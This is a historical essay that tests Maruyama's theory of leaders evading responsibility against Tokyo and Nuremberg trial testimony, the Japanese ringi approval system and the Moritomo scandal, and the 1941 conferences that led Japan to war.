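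Göring claimed the political acts he was proud of, admitted what bore his signature, and left responsibility for the murders to other men. The admission Maruyama quoted was an easy one, since the annexation had involved almost no fighting and had been very popular in Germany. Göring still treated the decision as his own when he told his prosecutor that he had firmly intended to destroy a republic. Maruyama had some reason to be struck by him, but was wrong to treat him as typical of the defendants at Nuremberg.

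### Blaming the dead

Jackson's closing speech of 26 July 1946 gives a very different picture of the German defendants. He said that when pressed, they all shifted the blame to other men, repeatedly naming Hitler, Himmler, Heydrich, Goebbels and Bormann, all dead or missing. He wondered at a fate that had left "only the guilty dead and only the innocent alive". *CENTURY DISCREDITED*, a New Zealand newspaper report on Papers Past, carried this passage under the words "Dead Men Blamed". The passage was public three years before Maruyama's essay came out.

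The text of Jackson's speech on Famous Trials, an online collection of court records, contains more support for Ushimura's case than he used. According to Jackson, the defendants mostly admitted that the crimes had taken place but argued that these "just happened" and followed no common plan. Almost all of them said they had lacked authority, knowledge or influence. Jackson then combined their stories into a mocking portrait of a government in which nobody had been in charge. Several of the pleas that Maruyama considered characteristically Japanese closely resemble those of the German defendants.

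| Plea | At Tokyo | At Nuremberg, as Jackson described it |
|---|---|---|
| I was against it | Koiso said he had opposed one policy after another, then worked for each once it was decided. | Schacht, the former economics minister, said he had stayed in the government to moderate it. |
| I had no power over it | Matsui said he could only tell his commanders his wishes about discipline. | Funk, Schacht's successor, said he always came up to the door but was not allowed in. |
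| I only handled the business | Mutō said his bureau did political paperwork, not politics. | The third man in the state had passed on Hitler's orders unread, like a postman. |
| Events took their course | Tōgō said an established policy was not at all simple to change. | The defendants said that the crimes had "just happened". |

Jackson was a prosecutor exaggerating for effect. But Maruyama's discussion of the Japanese defendants also started with an American prosecutor, Keenan, who complained that none of them admitted to having wanted the war. Jackson made much the same complaint about a different group of defendants, but Maruyama treated Keenan's as a clue to Japanese psychology.

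Jackson also quoted a contrasting statement by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who told the court that the leaders bore a "total responsibility" for the decisive matters and could not evade it after the catastrophe. Speer was one of more than twenty defendants, as Tōjō was at Tokyo.

The German excuses did differ from the Japanese ones in that they ended with Hitler, who really had made the decisions. Some of the German defendants even argued that a conspiracy was impossible under a dictator, because everyone had to obey him. The Japanese defendants could not say this about Tōjō, who had never had that kind of power. The only person whose orders none of them could refuse was the emperor, and they were determined not to name him.

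The two trials also had different kinds of defendants. Ushimura counts 15 army men, three naval officers and five career diplomats among the 28 defendants at Tokyo. Of the 24 men the Allies indicted at Nuremberg, only five were military, even counting Göring, and nearly all the others were Nazi party members or closely tied to the party. Maruyama was therefore comparing career officers and civil servants with men who had fought their way to power in a revolutionary movement. A better comparison would set Mutō beside Field Marshal Keitel, or Tōgō beside the German foreign minister Neurath. In Maruyama's own terms, the Allies had mostly tried officials in Tokyo and outlaws in Nuremberg, and outlaws are likely to talk more boldly than officials in any country.

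### Other observers in the courtroom

Like Maruyama, Bernard Röling, the Dutch judge at Tokyo, saw a national difference. He had visited the Nuremberg trial and thought the two groups of defendants were nothing alike. He recalled that the Japanese showed little emotion and, when questioned, seemed to answer as Japanese and not as individuals. Ushimura had already called this contrast too hasty in *A Dutchman's View of Japan* (1997). For example, Röling thought the Japanese had no bad conscience, but some of the defendants were deeply troubled by the mistreatment of prisoners.

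Röling's impression carries some weight because he sat in the courtroom for more than two years, but he did not know Japanese and relied on interpreters. Ushimura points out one mistake Röling made about the language. A Japanese acquaintance had told him that Tōjō addressed the court in the forms of speech used to servants, but Tōjō spoke politely throughout.

The writer Takeyama Michio, who later became Röling's friend, watched a session in late 1946 and also found the defendants unimpressive. In *"The Trial of Mr. Hyde" and Victors' Justice*, which Richard Minear translated in 2006, Takeyama imagines a prosecutor who calls the generals and politicians small-minded, lacking in insight and therefore ordinary. He thought modern organization, weapons and propaganda had given ordinary men enormous power, in Germany and Italy as well as Japan. His explanation did not involve the emperor or Japanese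 habits of mind, so observers could agree that the defendants were unimpressive and still disagree about why.

### Hirota and Tōjō

Ushimura's other main point is that two of the best-known Japanese defendants did not evade responsibility. One was Hirota Kōki, who was prime minister in 1936–37 and foreign minister before and after that, and the only civilian the court sentenced to death. When prosecutors questioned him before the trial, he told them a great deal about how the government had worked and repeatedly said that he was responsible and did not mean to avoid it. He offered no defense of himself in court.

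Ushimura contrasts Hirota with General Mazaki Jinzaburō, whom many suspected of being behind the army revolt of February 1936. Mazaki told the same interrogators at length that he was a minor figure, and they left him off the list of defendants. Ushimura suspects that Hirota was indicted because he was frank, and that he then deliberately chose a defense that would fail. This is a guess about motives, though a reasonable one. If it is right, Maruyama's sample is skewed because it leaves out some of the men who evaded responsibility most successfully.

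But Hirota's case is less damaging to Maruyama than Ushimura thinks. Saying "I am responsible" about everything and then explaining nothing is rather like the resignations that followed the 1923 attack on the crown prince. Maruyama's theory already covered people who atoned without explaining their decisions.

Tōjō gave a much fuller account. Between mid-January and 28 March 1946, an American prosecutor, John Fihelly, questioned him 51 times, on some days for about six hours. Tōjō had no lawyer with him and often told Fihelly more than he had asked. In the affidavit that his lawyers began presenting to the court on 26 December 1947, he explained that by "responsible" he meant that a matter fell within the duties of his office and that he was politically answerable for it. He was not admitting legal or criminal guilt. At the end, he separated the question of whether the war was lawful from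 the question of who was responsible for the defeat. He maintained to the last that it was a lawful war of self-defense, but said that he, as prime minister, was responsible for the defeat and wished to bear that responsibility.

Tōjō cited his official duties to show what he had to answer for, which is almost the reverse of retreating into jurisdiction, as Matsui and Mutō did when they cited the limits of their posts. He had a chance to retreat under cross-examination and did not take it. Keenan reminded him that he had earlier called himself a soldier and no diplomat, and asked whether he was now posing as an expert on diplomacy. Tōjō replied that he had only been describing his background, and that as prime minister he was a politician. His fellow defendant Shigemitsu wrote in his prison diary that Tōjō had not avoided responsibility in the least and had protected his subordinates and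 colleagues.

But Tōjō accepted responsibility for losing the war, while Maruyama wanted to know who had chosen to begin it. On that question, the defense argued that Japan had been provoked and had no real alternative. When Fihelly asked why Japan had attacked China despite having signed a treaty renouncing war, Tōjō appealed to Japanese public opinion and the emperor's declaration of war, both of which held that Japan had acted in self-defense. Ushimura, who clearly admires Tōjō's performance, does not address this. Tōjō defended the war and his place in the government that fought it, but he did not quite say that he had considered the alternatives and chosen war.

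Tōgō, who had been Tōjō's foreign minister, would not go as far as Tōjō did. When the presiding judge asked him whether an army that had advanced deep into China could be acting in self-defense, he said that this was going a little too far.

### An answer about the emperor's will

On 31 December 1947 Kido's lawyer, William Logan, asked Tōjō whether Kido had ever acted against the emperor's wish for peace. Tōjō answered that no Japanese subject would go against the emperor's will, least of all a high official. The presiding judge, William Webb, remarked at once that the reply had implications. If no official would disobey the emperor, and officials had taken Japan to war, then the emperor must have wanted the war or at least agreed to it.

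Few people in the courtroom wanted to hear this. The defendants were trying to protect the emperor, and the United States had decided to keep him on the throne. Minear points out in his introduction to Takeyama's essay that the court never had the emperor testify. The subject was already delicate. In August 1947, *WAR FOR JAPAN*, a press report in Papers Past, had described a senior tribunal official showing the Australian foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, an extract from Kido's diary and telling him it proved the emperor had ordered the war.

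According to later accounts, Keenan's side got word to Tōjō through intermediaries that he should correct himself. Keenan raised the matter again on 6 January 1948, and Tōjō explained that he had been expressing his feelings as a subject and that the emperor's responsibility was a separate issue. Chronicle (Levin)'s *TOJO'S EXCUSES* (1948) reported the next day that Tōjō now said Japan might have gone to war against Hirohito's will, and that the emperor had loved peace up to the moment the fighting began and throughout the war.

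An admirer of Maruyama could accept both answers. If ministers worked out for themselves what the emperor wanted, they could go to war in his name while believing that he disliked it. ibiblio's *APPENDIX No 8* reproduces similar testimony from Tōjō about the declaration of war. He said that the government changed the text at the emperor's wish to read that the war was "truly unavoidable and far from our wishes", and that it did so on the cabinet's responsibility.

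Yet Tōjō's correction is poor evidence for any theory of how Japan was governed. He changed his account within a week because the first version endangered the emperor, whom both the prosecution and the defense wanted to protect. His second answer shows what he was willing to say in January 1948, not what he believed about the emperor's wishes in November 1941.

The same doubt affects the rest of the transcript. The German defendants could name Hitler as the man who had decided because he was dead. If the Japanese defendants named nobody, the testimony alone cannot show whether there was nobody to name, as Maruyama thought, or whether they kept quiet about someone.

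### What testimony can show about 1941

Most of the defendants were trying to avoid execution, but Tōjō can hardly have expected to escape it. Chronicle (Levin)'s *CROWDS FLOCK TO HEAR TOJO'S TESTIMONY* (1947) made the same point while he was giving evidence, and reported that one Tokyo newspaper called it "tombstone testimony". Accepting responsibility was therefore less of a sacrifice than it looks, and he could still use his testimony to defend the war, his reputation and the emperor.

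Some defendants had begun shifting blame before the trial. In December 1945, on his way to prison, Kido told the Associated Press that Tōjō was an "indisputable war criminal" and argued strongly against trying Hirohito, according to *Tojo trial scheduled for January, Keenan discloses in Tokyo* (1945). Jackson had noticed that no German would accuse a living man, but Kido did so outside court, and his answer was neither slippery nor vague.

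The charges also influenced what the defendants said. When all of them pleaded not guilty in May 1946, many Japanese were furious at men who seemed to feel no guilt toward their own people. Ushimura replies that none of the 55 counts accused anyone of bringing ruin on Japan. They concerned crimes against the Allies and the laws of war. A defendant could deny those crimes and still think he had chosen war and that it was a bad choice. Ushimura adds that the Japanese word for guilt, *tsumi*, covers sin as well as crime, so "not guilty" sounded to the public like a claim to be morally blameless.

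Memory was another problem with the testimony. On 29 November 1941, two days before the final decision for war, the government met the senior statesmen, mostly former prime ministers, to explain where things stood with the United States. Admiral Okada Keisuke, who attended as one of the statesmen, testified in 1947 that Tōjō had refused to explain himself because the matters were state secrets. ibiblio's *APPENDIX No 4* reproduces testimony in which Tōjō, who was also there, flatly denied this. He said the government had answered the statesmen's questions, though he could not remember the details.

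Finally, some of the most important figures died before they could testify. General Sugiyama and Admiral Nagano, the army and navy chiefs of staff in 1941, had advised the emperor on operations in the last months of peace. Sugiyama killed himself in September 1945, and Nagano died in January 1947, before the defense opened its case. Konoe killed himself in December 1945.

The transcripts are still useful on procedure, where one can check a witness against laws and minutes, and they carry more weight when a defendant says something that hurts his own case. They also show which excuses the defendants thought respectable. Koiso told a foreign court that it was the Japanese way to work for a policy one had opposed, and he evidently expected this to count in his favor. That is some evidence of a shared norm, but it doesn't show that the norm governed what he and his colleagues did in 1941.

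### What survives

Maruyama's best reply to Ushimura is that the argument about institutions does not depend on the comparison with the Germans. His premises about the emperor's authority and the divided high offices rest on law and doctrine, and they would stand even if every defendant at Tokyo had confessed. Tōjō's lawyers supported the point about divided offices, telling the court that he had felt the weakness caused by the independence of the supreme command and had held frequent conferences to make up for it.

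The trial testimony is not reliable evidence of how Hirohito himself behaved, because almost everyone there had a reason to say that he had only followed advice.

Maruyama's premises about what office-holders thought lose most of the support that the trial seemed to give them. Several defendants did cite the limits of their posts when they had to answer for the war, but so did many Germans, and Tōjō mostly did not. The transcripts can only suggest whether these defendants had bowed to accomplished facts while they still had a choice. Ushimura's criticism does not affect Tōjō's 1943 reply to the parliamentary committee, but that reply is only one man's statement.

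The trial therefore doesn't prove Maruyama's conclusion that nobody took responsibility for the decision for war, though Tōjō's testimony doesn't refute it either. A defendant's acceptance or denial of responsibility in 1947 may not reflect what he felt or knew in 1941.

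## Ringi: approval from the bottom up

General Mutō told the Tokyo court that his bureau had handled political paperwork, not politics. Before and after the war, much of the paperwork in Japanese government offices followed a procedure called ringi, in which a junior official drafts a proposal and his superiors approve it in turn by stamping their seals. Writers on the Japanese bureaucracy have often blamed ringi for decisions that nobody takes responsibility for. If they are right, ordinary office routine might explain much of the irresponsibility that Maruyama traced to the emperor.

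### How a document travels

The word means roughly "respectfully asking for an opinion", according to Tanaka Mamoru's *りん議制の再検討* ("Ringi Re-examined"). Itō Yōhei's *行政改革と稟議制の変容* ("Administrative Reform and the Transformation of Ringi"), a study of how ministries handled documents in the 1950s and 1960s, describes the basic steps:

1. An official near the bottom of a ministry, who has no power to approve anything, writes a draft containing the proposed decision.
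2. The draft travels from lower ranks to higher ones, through every section and bureau with an interest in it. Each office examines it separately, and they don't normally meet to discuss it.
3. Each official who agrees adds his seal.
4. The draft reaches the minister or agency head, whose seal turns it into a decision.

Around 1960, government inspectors traced how the agriculture ministry handled applications for permits for certain farmland. These permits needed the minister's own approval unless the land was for public use. An official in the Agricultural Land Bureau drafted an answer to each application. Between his desk and the bureau chief's, the draft passed through 13 or 14 stages and collected 15 to 19 seals. The ministry took 40 days on average to deal with a case.

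Some of the delay came from how drafts were routed, since one that concerned several offices might return to its author after each office had seen it. At a meeting on office efficiency in 1952, the Finance Ministry reported that it now sent such drafts straight from one office to the next, and sent urgent ones to all the offices at once. An official from the Procurement Agency complained about people who carried a draft around and repeated the same explanation at every desk.

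### Tsuji's critique

The best-known critic of ringi was Tsuji Kiyoaki, a scholar of public administration. He developed his argument in Japanese in the 1950s and 1960s and presented it in English in *Decision-Making in the Japanese Government* (1968).

Tsuji thought that ringi spread responsibility too thinly, because every office concerned took part in the decision. When a farmland permit carries 19 seals, the clerk can say that his superiors approved it, and the superiors can say that they relied on the clerk. Tsuji also thought that ringi slowed the government down. An official who disliked a draft could keep it on his desk instead of arguing against it.

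His third complaint was that ringi weakened leadership. A senior official saw a proposal late, as a finished text, and had so many to seal each day that he often sealed them without reading them. Japanese officials called this a "blind seal". A minister who did this had the authority to decide but didn't treat the decision as his own.

Tsuji did see one advantage in ringi, according to Konishi Tokuō's *日本におけるセクショナリズムと稟議制の源流* ("The Origins of Sectionalism and Ringi in Japan"): nobody inside the organization was likely to object to a decision afterward, because everyone concerned had agreed to it. But requiring everyone's agreement also protected each section's territory, since every section kept its say.

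Some officials shared Tsuji's suspicions. Misawa Hitoshi of the National Personnel Authority wrote in 1950 that offices collected more seals than they needed in order to spread responsibility. He also complained about "walking dictionaries", veteran junior officials who knew all the precedents and shared them sparingly. Even a section chief had to flatter them to get anything done.

By the mid-1920s, some people in the Home Ministry wanted every paper to go to the bureau chief first thing in the morning, to put him back in charge. But bureau chiefs soon moved to other posts while the clerks stayed, and no chief could read everything. According to Itō, the chiefs apparently ended up stamping their seals on papers blindly. This evidence is the closest in time to Maruyama's period, but it concerns daily administration, and Itō leaves out major political questions.

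Similar procedures existed before the Meiji emperor took power. Konishi cites the historian Kasaya Kazuhiko's work on the Matsushiro domain, where requests for tax relief went from a local magistrate through a district magistrate to a senior retainer. The local magistrate wrote a proposed answer, and his superiors just confirmed it. This suggests that officials could push decisions upward without any doctrine of a sacred emperor, which fits Dore's doubt about Maruyama's explanation, though one domain's tax files are limited evidence about Japan in 1941.

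### Inoue's reply

In 1981 Inoue Seiichi, a former Agriculture Ministry official, argued that Tsuji had misunderstood how ministries worked. Tsuji had considered only documents that circulated from desk to desk, but officials carried other documents by hand and settled some matters orally or in writing without a ringi document.

Above all, Inoue wrote, officials consulted everyone concerned before they drafted anything. This is usually called *nemawashi*, which originally meant digging around a tree's roots before moving it. By the time a document existed, the offices had already agreed to its contents, so they sealed it quickly. Deputies could also approve papers for absent superiors. Ōmori Wataru later found similar arrangements in other ministries, along with deadlines for approval. Nishio Masaru, who followed Inoue on this point, added that officials decided important matters outside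 the ringi document.

Many scholars now accept Inoue's description, but he and Tsuji may have been describing different periods. Kitamura Jun's *稟議制論と文書管理* ("The Ringi Debate and Document Control", 2013) compares their accounts and finds a discontinuity between them. Kitamura suggested that ministries had changed their practice in the meantime, and Itō checked this against the ministries' own rules. He found that until the mid-1950s only the Finance Ministry had anything like the range of procedures Inoue described. Other ministries adopted them during the economic boom, when they had far more papers to handle and the government was holding down staff numbers. They also let lower offices decide more. After the Transport Ministry let its regional offices decide many bus and truck license applications, the average time for a license fell from 276 days to under 100.

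Inoue conceded that Tsuji might have been right about earlier years, so Tsuji's account is probably the better guide to the formal procedure in 1941. Officials may still have consulted one another informally long before any rule covered such consultation.

Inoue's reply answers the charge of slowness better than the charge of irresponsibility. If officials decide in conversations before anyone writes a draft, the seals show who consented but not who made the choice. Nishio noticed a related gap in the rules, which clearly defined the boundaries between sections but often left officials to judge case by case how high a matter had to go.

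Still, unlike a conversation, a sealed document leaves a record of which officials approved a proposal, so anyone who opens the file later can ask them why. The record is less useful when it has 19 names on it and most of those people only glanced at the text.

In 1963 a subcommittee of a government reform commission proposed replacing ringi with a "decision document". An official of section chief's rank or higher would write it, consult whomever he thought necessary, and give it to his direct superior. The superior would sign if he could answer for the consequences, and otherwise pass it to his own superior. Whoever signed last would be the only decision-maker and would bear responsibility for the result. The government chose to improve ringi instead. Tanaka, who had once set out the conditions for abolishing ringi, saw no sign ten years later that government was abandoning it. He suspected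 that it survived for good reasons as well as from inertia.

### The Moritomo documents

A recent scandal shows how far approved documents can support accountability. In June 2016 the Kinki Local Finance Bureau, a regional office of the Finance Ministry, sold state land near Osaka to Moritomo Gakuen, a private school operator. The following February, journalists reported that the land had sold for a tenth of the price of a similar plot of state land nearby, and that the wife of Prime Minister Abe Shinzō was honorary principal of the planned school. Abe told the Diet that neither he nor his wife had been involved in the sale.

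The ministry's approved documents on the sale recorded inquiries from people connected with politicians. The Osaka High Court's judgment of 19 December 2023 describes how officials responded, based largely on the ministry's own investigation. Two senior officials reported the entries to Sagawa Nobuhisa, the director-general of the ministry's Financial Bureau. He said that documents with such entries should not leave the ministry and should contain only the minimum. He gave no more specific instructions, but the two officials understood that they had to change the text.

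On Sunday 26 February 2017, Akagi Toshio, an official of the Kinki bureau, was out with his family when a superior called him in. He had had no part in the sale. Staff in Tokyo emailed him detailed instructions, and he deleted passages until about ten that night. When staff in Tokyo wanted further changes on 7 March, he told his department head, who instructed him not to make them. The next day Akagi emailed Tokyo to question whether they should revise the record of a decision already taken, particularly when government auditors were due to inspect it. But he added that his bureau would accept changes that the ministry made itself.

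His department head and an official in Tokyo then agreed by telephone that Akagi and his colleagues would do no more of the work, but that their bureau would cooperate to some extent. In April Sagawa heard that the Kinki bureau strongly objected, but he still wanted the necessary changes made. Akagi developed depression that July and killed himself the following March.

The original sale documents support Inoue's side, because they contained enough detail to alarm the people in charge. But once someone changes the text, a seal no longer shows what the official approved. The alteration hardly resembles ringi, because the pressure came from the top and officials passed it on by email, by telephone and in conversation. The court's account mentions no draft or seals authorizing the changes.

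The case also doesn't fit Tsuji's picture of weak leaders, since a remark from Sagawa was enough to set his subordinates to work. But responsibility became as scattered as Tsuji feared. Sagawa expressed a wish, his section heads interpreted it, their staff worked out the details, and Akagi made the deletions. Akagi believed that nobody could defy Sagawa, and that subordinates had overreacted and made the changes more extensive. Maruyama described ministers who worked out for themselves what the emperor wanted, and much the same thing can evidently happen in a ministry under a democratic constitution.

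The ministry's June 2018 report identified Sagawa as the person who had set the direction of the alterations and found that he deserved a three-month suspension. He had already resigned, so the ministry reduced his retirement pay instead. Prosecutors twice declined to charge him. In December 2021 the state accepted in full a claim by Akagi's widow, Masako, for about 107 million yen, and later said it would not seek repayment from Sagawa.

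She also sued Sagawa for 16.5 million yen. The High Court judges thought it fair to say that he had at least implicitly ordered the alterations, but they dismissed her claim because Japanese law makes the state, not the individual official, pay for harm done on duty. They reasoned that the threat of personal lawsuits could make officials too timid to do their jobs. They also thought that he might well owe her a sincere explanation and apology as a human being, but had no legal duty to give one. The Supreme Court upheld the result on 12 March 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Top Court Rejects Damages over MOF Paper Tampering*.

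Masako Akagi has had more success obtaining documents. In January 2025, Jiji Press reported, the Osaka High Court overturned the ministry's refusal to disclose material it had given to prosecutors. The ministry then released papers in batches, but the sixth, in March 2026, still contained no emails from Sagawa. In April, the ministry withheld a colleague's handwritten notebooks. The newspaper Shimbun Akahata reported that she sued again on 28 July 2026 over three notebooks and other material. According to the tabloid column *10.14に始まる森友文書の新たな「不開示」裁判で赤木雅子さんが意見陳述へ* (日刊ゲンダイ, 2026), ministry officials had earlier told her they intended to release the notebooks. The court scheduled the first hearing for 14 October.

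### Were wartime policy papers ringi?

Wartime policy papers started out much like ringi drafts. Middle-echelon officers, the section and bureau chiefs of the army and navy, wrote them for their superiors. Both services had to agree on the wording before a paper reached the Liaison Conference. The Imperial Conference later ratified the result, much as a minister seals a draft after thorough *nemawashi*. This process also helps explain Mutō's defense, since drafters could say they had no power to approve a paper and its approvers could say they had not written it.

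But the drafters were more than clerks. As a secretary of the Liaison Conference, Mutō could attend the meetings where ministers discussed his papers. The order of the signatures, however, doesn't show how much power such officers had over their superiors.

The men at the top also had less excuse than a minister with a pile of farmland permits to approve. The leading ministers and the chiefs of staff met repeatedly in 1941 and argued over the papers, unlike the offices Tsuji described. They may have felt that events left them no choice, but they could not plausibly claim to have put their seals on a decision for war without reading it.

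Slowness, the best-documented fault of ringi, doesn't fit the decision for war well either. Japan decided on war about four months after losing its American oil, even though many men could have delayed the decision. Operational orders followed a different route.

The biggest difference was that a ministry had one head, who could reject a draft or approve it over a section's objections, whereas the army and navy had no common head below the emperor. The drafters therefore had to keep rewording a paper until both services would accept it.

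## How the conferences of 1941 reached war

In April 1941 most of Japan's leaders wanted a settlement with the United States, and on 1 December they agreed to go to war with it. Over those months they held four Imperial Conferences and dozens of Liaison Conferences. Many of the papers and minutes survive, so one can trace how the wording changed between drafts and ask who could have refused at each stage.

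The fullest minutes are in the Sugiyama Memorandum, the Army General Staff's record of the conferences, named after the staff's chief. Ike Nobutaka translated the conference records into English in *Japan's Decision for War* (Stanford University Press, 1967). The staff's War Guidance Section wrote the Confidential War Diary. Its five or six officers, mostly majors and lieutenant colonels, served directly under the vice chief and drafted much of the national policy. Both army records show the other participants as the army saw them. Konoe gave his version in *Memoirs of Prince Konoye* (1946), which he wrote between his resignation in October 1941 and March 1942. He had an obvious interest in showing that he had tried to prevent the war.

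### The paper of 2 July

On 18 April Konoe called ministers and chiefs of staff together to discuss a draft understanding that had just arrived from Washington. According to Konoe, they favored accepting it with some changes, and the high command admitted that it had neither the confidence nor the preparations for an advance into Southeast Asia.

The historian Hosoya Chihiro (National Archives of Japan, 2007) explains that leaders in Tokyo mistook the draft for an American offer, though private go-betweens had written most of it. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, had attached four principles to any talks, including that nobody should change the status quo in the Pacific except by peaceful means. The principles did not reach Tokyo until mid-May.

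Meanwhile, mid-level officers were planning to occupy southern Indochina, which would give Japan bases within reach of Malaya and the oil of the Dutch East Indies. The army and navy agreed on a text on 12 June. Hosoya thinks the cabinet, and probably Konoe, did not know about this planning.

Ten days later Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and the Army General Staff wanted to attack the Soviet Far East. The navy firmly opposed this. Foreign Minister Matsuoka had been calling for an attack on Singapore but suddenly demanded one on the Soviet Union instead.

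The paper that the Imperial Conference approved on 2 July listed three policies side by side: settling the war in China, advancing south, and solving the northern problem if circumstances allowed. Moriyama uses it to illustrate two habits he finds throughout the period's policy papers. One is double-entry drafting (*ryōron heiki*), in which the drafters write incompatible policies into one document so that every party can accept it. The other is non-decision (*hikettei*), in which they leave out or postpone the essential point. When he writes the word, he adds a second character, also read *hi*, that means "avoid".

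The July paper postponed many decisions. Japan would prepare to fight the Soviet Union but decide for itself whether to do so. If the United States entered the European war, Japan would honor its alliance with Germany but decide for itself whether to use force. A stock sentence at the end left all concrete measures to be decided later.

The paper also declared that Japan would "not refuse war with Britain and the United States". Moriyama considers this a bluff to win over Matsuoka. The historian Hatano Sumio (National Archives of Japan, 2007), who traced the drafting through the Confidential War Diary, thinks the navy wanted the phrase to counter the army's northern plans and to get more money for ships. Both historians agree that hardly anyone in either service had decided to fight the United States.

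The drafters knew that their texts did not always reflect their views. On 27 June a War Guidance officer complained that the chief of the operations section had accused his group of having no will to go north. He wrote that the group was in fact leaning north, but that "a composition is a composition" and this could not be helped in a country where the army and navy had equal standing. Hatano calls the whole process an empty essay-writing contest.

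Matsuoka objected to the southern move because he thought it would lead to a clash with the United States, but he lost much of his credibility by proposing a different war. Konoe could have refused his consent. He brought down his cabinet that month solely to remove Matsuoka, and the occupation went ahead.

### The oil embargo

On 24 July, with Japanese ships already gathering off Hainan, President Roosevelt offered Japan access to Indochina's food and raw materials if it left the country neutral. In Hosoya's view, the government could do nothing because the operation was already in motion. Legally it could still have asked the chiefs of staff to halt, but Konoe had not seen much danger in moving into Indochina. He was shocked when Shidehara Kijūrō, a former foreign minister, told him it would mean war with the United States. The War Guidance Section was just as confident. On 25 July its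 diarist wrote that he was convinced there would be no embargo as long as Japan stopped at Indochina.

He was proved wrong within days, when the United States froze Japanese assets. It still issued some licenses for oil exports, but it never told Japan how to pay for the oil. Moriyama writes that this was in practice a complete embargo.

The men who could have stopped the occupation of southern Indochina let it go ahead because they did not expect serious consequences. Konoe and the staffs chose the occupation and badly misjudged its effects, which is not what Maruyama meant by irresponsibility.

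Under the embargo, waiting would also weaken Japan. Louis Morton's essay *Japan's Decision for War*, which shares its title with Ike's book, reports that Admiral Nagano told the emperor the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. Suzuki, at the Planning Board, expected the blockade to cause Japan's collapse within two years. Shortly before his fall, Konoe had the board reexamine the problem, and it reported that oil was the only serious shortage and that two billion yen spent on synthetic oil would yield 530,000 tons by the end of 1943 and four million tons by the end of 1944. These figures may have been too optimistic, but Japan's leaders did have a proposal for holding out without a war.

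Konoe put his hopes in a meeting with Roosevelt. The chief cabinet secretary, Tomita Kenji, had suggested it, according to the National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS). But Matsuoka had already cabled the July paper to Japan's embassies. He had removed the phrase about not refusing war, but the text still contained the advance to the south. American codebreakers read it a month late, just as Ambassador Nomura Kichisaburō was proposing the meeting. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, concluded that the invitation was a ruse to stop the United States from acting. The paper's drafters had wanted to keep the peace between the army and navy, but officials in Washington took it as evidence of a settled plan.

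The officers in Tokyo did not know what they wanted from the meeting either. On 29 August the War Guidance diarist predicted that if the two leaders met, they would reach some compromise, which would be the first step in surrendering to America. But he added that he did not want war and hoped to avoid one that might last a hundred years.

### A deadline for the talks

The policy of 6 September began as a draft that the navy gave the army on 16 August. Under the draft, Japan would prepare for war "without deciding on war", negotiate in the meantime, and use force if it found no way out.

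The army disliked the words "without deciding on war" because, according to Hatano, it had to move huge numbers of men and supplies and normally did so only after a decision to fight. A navy, by contrast, can put its fleet on a war footing and still call off the war. The two sides argued for about two weeks. Major General Tanaka Shin'ichi, chief of operations at the Army General Staff, insisted that the paper contain a decision for war.

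Their compromise had three main points:

1. Japan would complete its preparations for war by about late October, "determined not to shrink from war" with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands.
2. Alongside this, it would use every diplomatic means to get its demands accepted.
3. If by early October there was no prospect of this, it would immediately decide to open hostilities.

The first two points are double-entry drafting. The army could read "determined not to shrink from war" as the decision it needed to begin mobilizing, while the navy took it to mean only a state of readiness. Konoe could cite the second point and say that diplomacy continued. But the two policies conflicted, because moving troops made the talks harder and the troops would be hard to call back. In his diary for 3 September, Fujii Shigeru, a commander in the Navy Ministry, wrote that once the army began to mobilize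 it would charge ahead, and that only the emperor's authority could restrain it.

The third point sets an October deadline for deciding on war, not for starting it, and does not say who will judge whether any prospect remains. Morton quotes a translation that reads "immediately make up our minds to get ready for war", but notes that the Japanese literally means "decide to open hostilities". He adds that Konoe apparently did not regard the clause as a decision for war, whereas Tōjō did.

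Hatano places the deadline in mid-October and thinks the army accepted the paper because of it. With a date to work toward, the army could mobilize without a decision. The deadline thus settled the quarrel between the services by making the diplomats work to the army's timetable.

The Foreign Ministry had almost no part in writing this policy, but the officers let it help with the proposals to the United States. It tried to have Japan agree in principle to withdraw from China, while the Army Ministry wanted to keep troops there permanently. Lieutenant Colonel Ishii Akiho, who wrote the army's demand into the text, later recalled that he had not meant to wreck the negotiations. He admitted that others then used the clause to justify doing so.

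On 5 September the emperor asked Konoe why the paper put war preparations ahead of diplomacy, and Konoe assured him that the order meant nothing. At the conference the next morning Hara Yoshimichi, the president of the Privy Council, raised the same point. Navy Minister Oikawa answered, and the chiefs of staff said nothing until the emperor remarked on their silence. Nagano explained that he had taken Oikawa to be speaking for the high command as well. Everyone who spoke agreed that diplomacy came first, and they approved the text unchanged.

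As prime minister, Konoe had the clearest chance to stop this. He could have refused the deadline, although he would probably have had to resign. He seems to have expected to meet Roosevelt before the deadline mattered. On the evening of the conference he dined secretly with the American ambassador, Joseph Grew, and told him that the whole cabinet, including the army and navy, wanted the talks to succeed. In his memoir he admits that the conference had fixed a point beyond which negotiations could not go.

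### Sunday at Ogikubo

On 24 September the chiefs of staff asked in writing for a decision by 15 October. On 2 October Hull sent a long memorandum that repeated his four principles and put off the meeting with Roosevelt. The army's department heads met three days later and concluded that diplomacy had no prospects and that Japan needed an Imperial Conference to decide on war.

Konoe invited Toyoda, Tōjō, Oikawa and Suzuki to his house at Ogikubo on Sunday 12 October, his fiftieth birthday. They talked from two until six. Konoe already knew what Oikawa would say. Rear Admiral Oka Takazumi, the head of the Naval Affairs Bureau, had sent word to Tomita that the navy wanted to avoid war but could not say so openly, and that Oikawa would leave the decision to the prime minister.

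Oikawa did so at once, saying that Japan had to choose between war and peace there and then, and that he would like to leave the choice entirely to Konoe. If they chose peace, he said, they should make some concessions and see the talks through. He did not want to negotiate for two or three more months and then hear that Japan had to fight after all.

Konoe replied that if he had to choose that day, he would continue the negotiations. Tōjō objected that this was too hasty. He argued that they should first establish whether the talks had any chance, because if they did not, Japan would only lose its best time to fight. He asked Toyoda, who answered that it depended on the terms and that the hardest problem was the troops in China. Toyoda said there was no hope if the army would not give way at all, but there might be some if it made even small concessions. Tōjō said that keeping troops in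 China was a matter of life and death for the army and that he could not concede anything.

Konoe and Toyoda then suggested a way around the problem, which Tōjō summarized in his trial testimony (reproduced on ibiblio under the misspelled title *War Minister Togo's Testimony*). Japan would agree to withdraw all its troops, as the Americans wanted, and then negotiate with China to station some there again. Konoe urged Tōjō to forget about the glory and take the fruits. Tōjō refused, and the meeting ended without a decision.

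The discussion was circular. Tōjō would not continue the talks unless they had a chance of success, but Toyoda thought their chances depended mainly on what Tōjō would concede. The September paper had made Japan's next step depend on whether there was any prospect of success, treating this as a fact to be discovered even though it was largely up to the men in the room.

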